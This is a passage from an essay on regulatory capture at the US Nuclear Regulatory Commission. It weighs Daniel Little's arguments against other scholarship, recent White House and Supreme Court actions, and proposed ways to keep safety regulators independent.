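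### Production pressure, Congress and complacency

Little has much less evidence about production pressure. He points to the Soviet Union, where demand for energy influenced the choice of reactor at Chernobyl, but he doesn't identify an NRC decision that production pressure changed. A better example comes from June 2026. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reports that the NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, said soaring power needs required regulators to license reactors more quickly.

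Little quotes Perrow's account of Pete Domenici, a pro-nuclear senator whose subcommittee controlled the NRC's budget. The NRC had become stricter after a critical story in Time magazine, and the industry complained to the subcommittee. Domenici commissioned a study from a consulting group that the industry also used, then said the agency could manage with $90 million less, 700 fewer employees and far fewer inspections. The tougher inspections ended soon after this threat. Lochbaum concluded that the NRC "is as good a regulator as Congress permits it to be."

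If this account is accurate, it comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than anything else in the post, because it includes deliberate action by the industry and a shift in policy soon afterwards. But Little has the account third-hand, through Perrow and a 2003 newspaper report. Domenici's figures were also a proposal, and the account doesn't establish that the agency would have kept up the inspections without that proposal.

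The complacency Little describes resembles Kwak's cultural capture. Little thinks many senior nuclear engineers regard the public's fear of nuclear power as entirely misplaced. To dispute their view, he cites a study by Rose and Sweeting, who counted past core-melt accidents worldwide and estimated a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years. At that rate, 98 reactors would have a core melt about every 38 years. No American power reactor has had one since Three Mile Island in 1979, which is a little better than the estimate, but the record is much too short to prove the engineers right. Rose and Sweeting had to use accident lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list.

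### Measuring safety culture

Three years later, in *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety*, Little used a better source, the work of NRC official historian Thomas Wellock, to explain why the NRC found it so hard to regulate how companies manage their plants. The accident at Three Mile Island had convinced people inside and outside the agency that management mattered. But the NRC would regulate management and safety culture only if researchers could measure them and put the results into a probabilistic risk assessment.

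Such an assessment estimates how often a plant will have a serious accident by breaking each possible accident into steps. Analysts start with an event such as the loss of outside power, estimate how often it happens, and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, all its backup generators fail in one outage out of 1,000, and one time in ten the operators then fail to restore power in time. This sequence would damage the core about once in 200,000 years. Analysts do the same for every other sequence they can identify, add up the frequencies, and estimate the harm each accident would cause.

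Safety culture is difficult to include in a risk calculation because it can change many of the failure probabilities at once. For example, bad maintenance might raise the chance that all the generators fail from one in 1,000 to one in 100, making the accident sequence ten times as likely. Nobody knows how to estimate that increase from an interview with the plant's manager.

The NRC tried to assess plant management, and commissioned research from the Battelle institute in 1982. In 1988 a National Academy of Sciences panel urged it to give management a high priority, and it then hired behavioural scientists at Brookhaven Laboratory. They identified more than 20 promising factors, in areas like communication and decision making, and recommended surveys, checklists and structured interviews. The work was expensive, plant operators fought it as intrusive, and the researchers struggled to show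 that these factors correlated with how safely plants performed. The NRC gave up on assessing management directly and adopted an oversight process based on quantitative indicators.

In the mid-1980s the NRC had also deferred to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up in 1979 to raise its own standards. Little sees this as a way of avoiding friction with the companies. It resembles the delegation at the Federal Aviation Administration, but the NRC left management to the industry partly because it doubted that a regulator should be involved in management at all. Many at the agency believed that if inspectors told managers how to run their business, the managers would stop feeling responsible for safety.

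Indicators can miss serious damage, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC had wanted the plant inspected by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely to limit the cost to the plant's owner, FirstEnergy. As in the Boeing case, the regulator was too accommodating but was also deceived. FirstEnergy accepted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information.

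Little reports that the NRC then imposed new organisational requirements on Davis-Besse but not on other plants, and concludes that the agency is "currently incapable" of taking organisational risks seriously. This conclusion is too strong, because after Davis-Besse the NRC revised its oversight of all plants to include qualitative judgements about safety culture. It later issued a policy statement on the subject, though this doesn't bind the companies.

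Little's more interesting objection is that the NRC asked for the wrong kind of proof. He argues that sociologists have valid methods that don't produce a number, and that an agency shouldn't ignore their findings just because they won't fit into a risk model. I find this a persuasive reason to send better-trained inspectors, but a less persuasive one to penalise a company over a trait that researchers couldn't link to safety. The companies clearly resisted, but the weak correlations gave the NRC a reason to stop that was unrelated to capture.

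### The charge that the NRC is too strict

Many people who follow the NRC have the opposite complaint. Stein calculates in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that since 2019 the commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules from the staff, although their procedures allow 18 to 60 days. They finished only 20% of these votes on time. A rule on emergency planning for advanced reactors waited more than 18 months.

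A slow regulator isn't necessarily a strict one, because delay can hold up safety rules as well as reactors. One of Stein's examples is a proposed cyber security rule from 2017, which the commissioners ignored for years and the agency withdrew in 2025. Still, delay is expensive for a company trying to build something new, and Little doesn't weigh, in either post, the harm done by the coal and gas plants that keep running when nobody builds a reactor. If the NRC has been too cautious about new reactors, some of what he regards as industry pressure may have pushed it in the right direction.

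Congress has largely sided with the critics. In 2019 it told the NRC to modernise its licensing, and in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 it directed the agency to facilitate the use of nuclear technology while continuing to protect public health and safety.

### The White House and the NRC since 2025

President Trump went much further. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause, the first dismissal of a sitting commissioner in the agency's history. The Supreme Court has since upheld the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. Geiger (2026) reports in *The transformation of the NRC* that the agency lost more than 500 of its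 roughly 2,800 staff during 2025, including its general counsel and many of its most senior technical experts.

The commission has had five members again since December 2025. Three have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. Nieh was a vice president at Southern Nuclear, but he had also spent more than 20 years at the NRC and is the first commissioner to have been an NRC resident inspector. His career could support either side of the revolving-door argument. He has promised that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment."

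The overhaul covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter from senior Democrats Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They asked Nieh how the NRC had evaluated the combined effect of the changes on safety. They were particularly worried about a proposal to drop the rule that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when doses are already below the legal limits.

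Nieh told reporters that the NRC was removing ambiguity and that the exposure standards were not changing, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The industry's trade association supports the change and expects companies to keep reducing doses. But the exceptions may grow even if the basic limits stay the same. Kaptur and Murray point out that the proposal would also let companies average workers' doses over several years and, in some circumstances, request higher limits for the public.

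In July 2025, E&E News reported that an official from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, had told the NRC to "rubber-stamp" reactor designs that the Energy Department had already approved. The rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 is more careful. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies may use test data from government demonstration reactors, but must still prove that they comply with NRC requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety.

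In November the NRC announced that it would limit reviews by its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman endorsed the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The change may well save time on familiar designs, but it requires someone to decide in advance which issues are significant. Familiar reactors can also have serious safety problems, as the corroded lid on the old reactor at Davis-Besse showed.

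### Whether political control is capture

In Scientific American's *Killing a Nuclear Watchdog's Independence Threatens Disaster*, nuclear engineers Katy Huff, Paul Wilson and Michael Corradini describe the February 2025 order as regulatory capture by the president's office, because it would let political reasons override the public's interest in safety. They compare it with the Soviet Union, where leaders put national pride ahead of dealing with a known flaw in the control rods at Chernobyl.

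Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is capture only if the industry brought it about. It also doesn't fit Little's definition, in which private owners use their economic power to influence the regulator. It looks more like Carrigan's account of offshore drilling, where an agency followed elected politicians who wanted more energy. Stein adds that the NRC has never been fully independent of politics, since presidents choose the commissioners and approve the agency's budget, and Congress can direct it by law. But Congress gave commissioners fixed terms and allowed presidents to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A president who dismisses a commissioner without cause can't easily claim to be doing what Congress wanted.

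*The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former commissioners and senior staff. One participant said that certain reactor startups, and backers with access to the White House, were behind the May 2025 orders. The same person thought that established applicants such as TerraPower and X-energy were happy with the NRC. If this is right, part of the industry may have captured the regulator through the president, much as the aviation industry used Congress in 2018. But the claim comes from one anonymous participant, and proving it would require drafts, meeting records or testimony from the people involved.

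Political control could also make later capture easier, whoever was behind the orders. A company that wants a weaker rule may now need to persuade only the White House, instead of a majority of five commissioners with fixed terms. Participants in the discussion said the dismissal had already had a chilling effect inside the agency. One expected the NRC to stop publishing the commissioners' written votes, from which outsiders had learned who opposed the vent filters and why.

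## What could keep a safety regulator independent

In December 2019, Little set out Perrow's reasons for thinking that safety agencies fail, then asked whether any constituency for safety is strong enough to offset corporate power. He thinks public opinion occasionally is, but that it is usually too local, as it was over the Shoreham reactor, and that companies can generally outlast it.

Little is more hopeful about public-interest organisations such as the Union of Concerned Scientists and Friends of the Earth. In the Understanding Society post, he credits them with national support, resources and the ability to work on a subject for years. Kwak is more doubtful, arguing that such groups cover too many issues and probably lack the "staying power to knock on regulators' doors month-in, month-out" (cited in Whitehouse and Leach 2013, *Afterword to Preventing Regulatory Capture*). Nuclear power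 may be an exception because specialist critics like Lochbaum and Lyman follow the regulator closely, though even they argued for filtered vents and lost. Little names no equivalent group for motorway bridges or aircraft certification, and it is hard to see who would donate to one before an accident.

Little's other candidate is investigative journalism. He predicted that newspaper coverage of the 737 MAX would almost certainly improve aircraft safety regulation. Congress tightened the rules on delegation a year later, though 346 deaths had also made the subject hard to ignore. Moss and Carpenter describe some historical evidence that press coverage matters, from a study by David Moss and Mary Oey of three major cases in which weakly organised interests beat strong ones. In each case, Congress acted after horror stories appeared in the press. For example, after national coverage of the contamination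 at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed the 1980 Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections.

This evidence is about legislators, who answer to voters. It is less useful for understanding an inspectorate whose failures nobody has noticed yet, since the press rarely reports a skipped inspection until something collapses.

Two months earlier, in his post on delegation at the FAA, Little had described the organisational question of what form of oversight would make a dangerous industry safer as "much harder". He thought that even without the hostility to regulation that has been common in American politics since the Reagan years, regulators would still struggle with expertise, funding and the industry's power to resist. Neither Understanding Society post offers a detailed design for oversight. The counterweights he suggests also do little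 about expertise or funding, since newspaper coverage, for example, can give an agency a reason to be strict but can't supply it with engineers.

### Dependence on the industry's knowledge

The political scientist Nolan McCarty examines the problem of expertise with a mathematical model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn about this only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The main result is that as policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants, even without bribes or threats.

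The model also implies that a tough agency discourages a firm from investing in self-regulation. When the two want different things, the firm fears that the agency will exploit the resulting information. An engine manufacturer, for example, may prefer not to pay for a better test for cracks if it expects the regulator to respond by ordering many more repairs. According to Wallach, a legislature in McCarty's model might therefore do better with an agency that sympathises with the firm. This result challenges Little and Perrow, who treat sympathetic commissioners as part of the problem.

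Wallach questions two of the assumptions behind these results: that anyone who spends enough can find out what a rule would do, and that firms fully understand the social costs of their own behaviour. The second seems especially doubtful for safety. Boeing knew far more than the FAA about MCAS, but it misjudged how pilots would react when the system went wrong. Deferring to a company in this position doesn't give a regulator the knowledge it lacks, because the company lacks it too.

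Moss and Carpenter take a different lesson from McCarty, that decisions can favour an industry even when the regulator is honestly pursuing the public interest. The public may still be better off than if the government had banned the activity or left it alone. They add that complexity doesn't always have this effect. In American drug regulation, they think the information that regulation produces outweighs the problem.

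The obvious remedy is for the agency to employ its own experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor to the book, compared three public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies were considerably more independent of the industries they regulated, and he attributes this partly to the scientific competence they had built up. McCarty recommends training and career paths that depend less on the regulated industry. These might also reduce the influence of the revolving door, since an engineer who can rise within the agency has less reason to impress a manufacturer.

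Wallach disputes Cuéllar's evidence. He objects that Cuéllar treats the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as a plain victory for the public, although people had honest reasons to think the agency was exceeding its powers. The tobacco company Philip Morris later lobbied for FDA regulation, possibly to keep out new competitors. Expertise is also expensive, as Elwell's estimate of 10,000 extra FAA employees suggests. But checking a company's most important claims takes far fewer people than redoing all its work.

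The agency should still listen to the industry. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, points out that companies trying to influence regulation produce useful information, and that they pay for it because they hope to benefit. A regulator that shut them out would lose some of that information. With in-house experts, it can hear the industry's case and find the flaws in it.

Some economists have proposed splitting oversight between several regulators instead. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue that this limits what each regulator knows and can offer in a deal, which makes collusion with the industry harder. This could help against bribery or an implicit promise of a job. But Moss and Carpenter warn that if the problem is regulators' ignorance, splitting oversight may make it worse by leaving each agency with less capacity and more dependent on the industry's help.

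### Advocates and outside experts

Governments can also offset the industry's influence by helping others argue against it. Schwarcz (2014), in *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs*, describes two ways to do this. A government office can represent the public in particular proceedings, as many American states arranged for utility rates in the 1970s and 1980s. Or the government can help outside groups take part, by giving them seats on advisory panels or reimbursing their costs. Both are meant to correct one-sided participation, where officials hear regularly from the industry and rarely from anyone else. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, report Schwarcz's conclusion that combining the two most successful kinds of programme could work especially well.

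American insurance regulators have tried this for more than thirty years. Their association, the NAIC, has 23 funded consumer representatives for 2026. Birny Birnbaum, for years the most visible of them, was disappointed with the results. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Longtime consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum to retire from NAIC duties*, he said that regulators "sort of listen" to him but that the industry "just has a lot more influence". He is only one advocate, and consumers might have done worse without him. Still, his experience suggests that representation falls well short of equal influence. An advocate for airline passengers would also need engineers who could challenge the manufacturer's.

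Kwak suggests that agencies appoint "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view. This is a remedy for cultural capture, because officials who share the industry's outlook may not notice that they have stopped considering alternatives. However, colleagues may learn to discount the advocates' objections because objecting is their job.

He also favours boards of outside academics to review an agency's data and methods, so that the industry isn't its only source of expert opinion. But academics may depend on the industry too. Luigi Zingales argues in the same book that business interests have captured much of academic economics, because economists want companies' data and board seats, and something similar could happen in engineering. Independent experts may also simply agree with the industry, as the NRC's advisory committee did when it endorsed an alternative to mandatory vent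 filters. That counts against having the committee only if one assumes that the stricter option is always right.

### Review by courts and the White House

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Moss and Carpenter cite Steven Croley's argument that this helps weaker groups most, because companies would follow the agency's work closely even without it. The procedure makes it harder to arrange a rule in private. It has much less effect on inspections and enforcement, and would not have exposed the NRC's decision to let Davis-Besse keep running.

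Courts can strike down a rule if its reasoning or evidence is poor. Federal judges have life tenure, so companies have less to offer or threaten them with. But Elizabeth Magill, who wants to expand judicial review, accepts that review begins only after a regulation is in place, and only if someone with the legal right to sue brings a case. This is a serious limitation for safety, where the complaint is often that no rule exists.

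The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) also reviews agencies' major rules and their cost-benefit analyses. Livermore and Revesz, in *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, argue that a generalist office like this is harder to capture than a specialist agency. A nuclear company deals with the NRC year after year, so it benefits from building good relationships with the agency's officials. It would gain less from doing the same at OIRA, because most of that office's work concerns other industries.

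OIRA mainly reviews what agencies propose to do, so it has nothing to review when an industry has persuaded its regulator to do nothing. In *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (2013), Livermore and Revesz acknowledge that special interests may seek delay and weak rules as often as excessive ones. They propose that OIRA also examine petitions for new rules that agencies have rejected or left unanswered. That would be an improvement for safety, although somebody would first have to know enough to file a petition.

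The law professor Steinzor (2012) would instead abolish OIRA's role in regulation and end White House review of individual rules. Rules against rare disasters have difficulty passing a cost-benefit test. A reviewer who counted only the benefits that the NRC's staff could quantify would have rejected vent filters at once. The effect of review also depends on whose interests the reviewer serves. By Livermore and Revesz's reasoning, the February 2025 order that extended White House review to independent agencies might protect the NRC from the nuclear industry. But if the president listens to reactor startups, as one former insider alleged, the order gives them a second chance to weaken any rule they dislike.

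### The case against despair

Moss and Carpenter think their book's most important finding may be that many agencies already have "surprisingly strong immune systems" that prevent the worst forms of capture. Courts, the press and public comment are part of these defenses. Perrow is much gloomier. He thinks agencies that regulate risky activities or plan for disasters are especially likely to fail, and he regards Congress as both the branch closest to the people and the one that corporations and local interests influence most.

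Part of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. Moss and Carpenter judge a regulation by whether the public would be better off without it, while Perrow judges an agency by whether it can prevent catastrophes. An agency that prevents nine out of ten serious accidents easily passes the first test, but people will remember the one it failed to prevent.

The evidence on both sides is also biased. Perrow writes mostly about agencies notorious for failing, such as FEMA. Moss and Carpenter infer that the worst capture is rare partly because credible evidence of it is hard to find, yet they set a standard of proof that they admit will miss some real cases. Their conclusion seems a better argument against abolishing regulators than for trusting any particular one. Whitehouse and Leach, who are sympathetic to the book, say there will never be a "silver bullet". They also complain that Congress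 usually investigates a regulator only after a disaster, and Whitehouse has pressed for an inspector general to look for capture throughout the government.

### Formal independence

Governments can also protect a regulator from outside direction by law. A fixed term allows a commissioner to stay on after the president who appointed them has left office. Limits on dismissal stop a president from removing a commissioner over an unwelcome vote. Separate funding prevents legislators from threatening budget cuts, a tactic Domenici reportedly used against the NRC.

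All of these safeguards block pressure from politicians. They block the industry's influence only when it works through politicians, and they do nothing about a commissioner who already agrees with the industry. A fixed term even protects that commissioner from a president who wants stricter enforcement.

Separate funding can create a new dependence if the money comes from the industry. Wallach reports Carpenter's argument that the FDA's reliance on fees from drug companies let the industry shape the debate about regulation and led to hurried, lax reviews. The danger is probably greatest where companies can bargain over the fees. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed by law would give them less leverage.

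More independence from elected politicians isn't always better. Carpenter and Moss note that when an agency weakens regulation without voters' express approval, this is often because it has become more independent of the legislature. Insulating the FAA from Congress would have blocked both the help Congress gave the aviation industry in 2018 and the restraints it imposed in 2020.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has compiled data on the formal independence of regulators in 33 of its members. In the Regulatory Review essay *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence*, OECD staff describe these data and a follow-up study of how 48 regulators handle pressure in practice. They conclude that legal design helps but isn't enough to make a regulator independent, and that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than a separate body. Pressure tends to build at particular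 moments, such as when an election coincides with a rise in oil prices and a change in the agency's leadership. The essay doesn't report whether regulators with fixed terms, protection from dismissal or their own funding make better decisions.

The United States has now largely lost one of these protections. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a cause. The law allowed commissioners to be dismissed only for specified faults, as it did at the NRC, and the ABA Journal reports that Slaughter won in the lower courts. Those courts relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect commissioners this way. According to Ballotpedia, the Supreme Court had already narrowed that precedent in 2020 and 2021, in cases about the heads of two financial regulators.

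On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Congress may not limit the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's summary of the ruling, *The End of the Independent Agency*. On the same day the Court declined to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, but the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as a narrow one about his failure to let her argue her case. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the Federal Reserve's board and courts such as the Tax Court, according to McGraw Hill's *Trump v. Slaughter Supreme Court Ruling Explained* (2026). Neither example does much to protect a safety regulator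 that writes and enforces rules.

The ruling makes only a limited difference to Little's cases. The FAA, the railroad regulator and the old offshore drilling agency all sat inside government departments whose secretaries the president could already dismiss. Of the American agencies he accuses of capture, only the NRC had commissioners whom the president could not dismiss at will. They had this protection throughout the period he criticises, so it clearly wasn't enough to satisfy him. Losing it could still do harm, because a commissioner who can lose the job over a single vote has a strong reason not to dissent as Macfarlane did over the vent filters. The holding covers the heads of agencies, which leaves Congress some room to protect the engineers and inspectors who work for them, though the heads will still decide whether to act on what the inspectors find.
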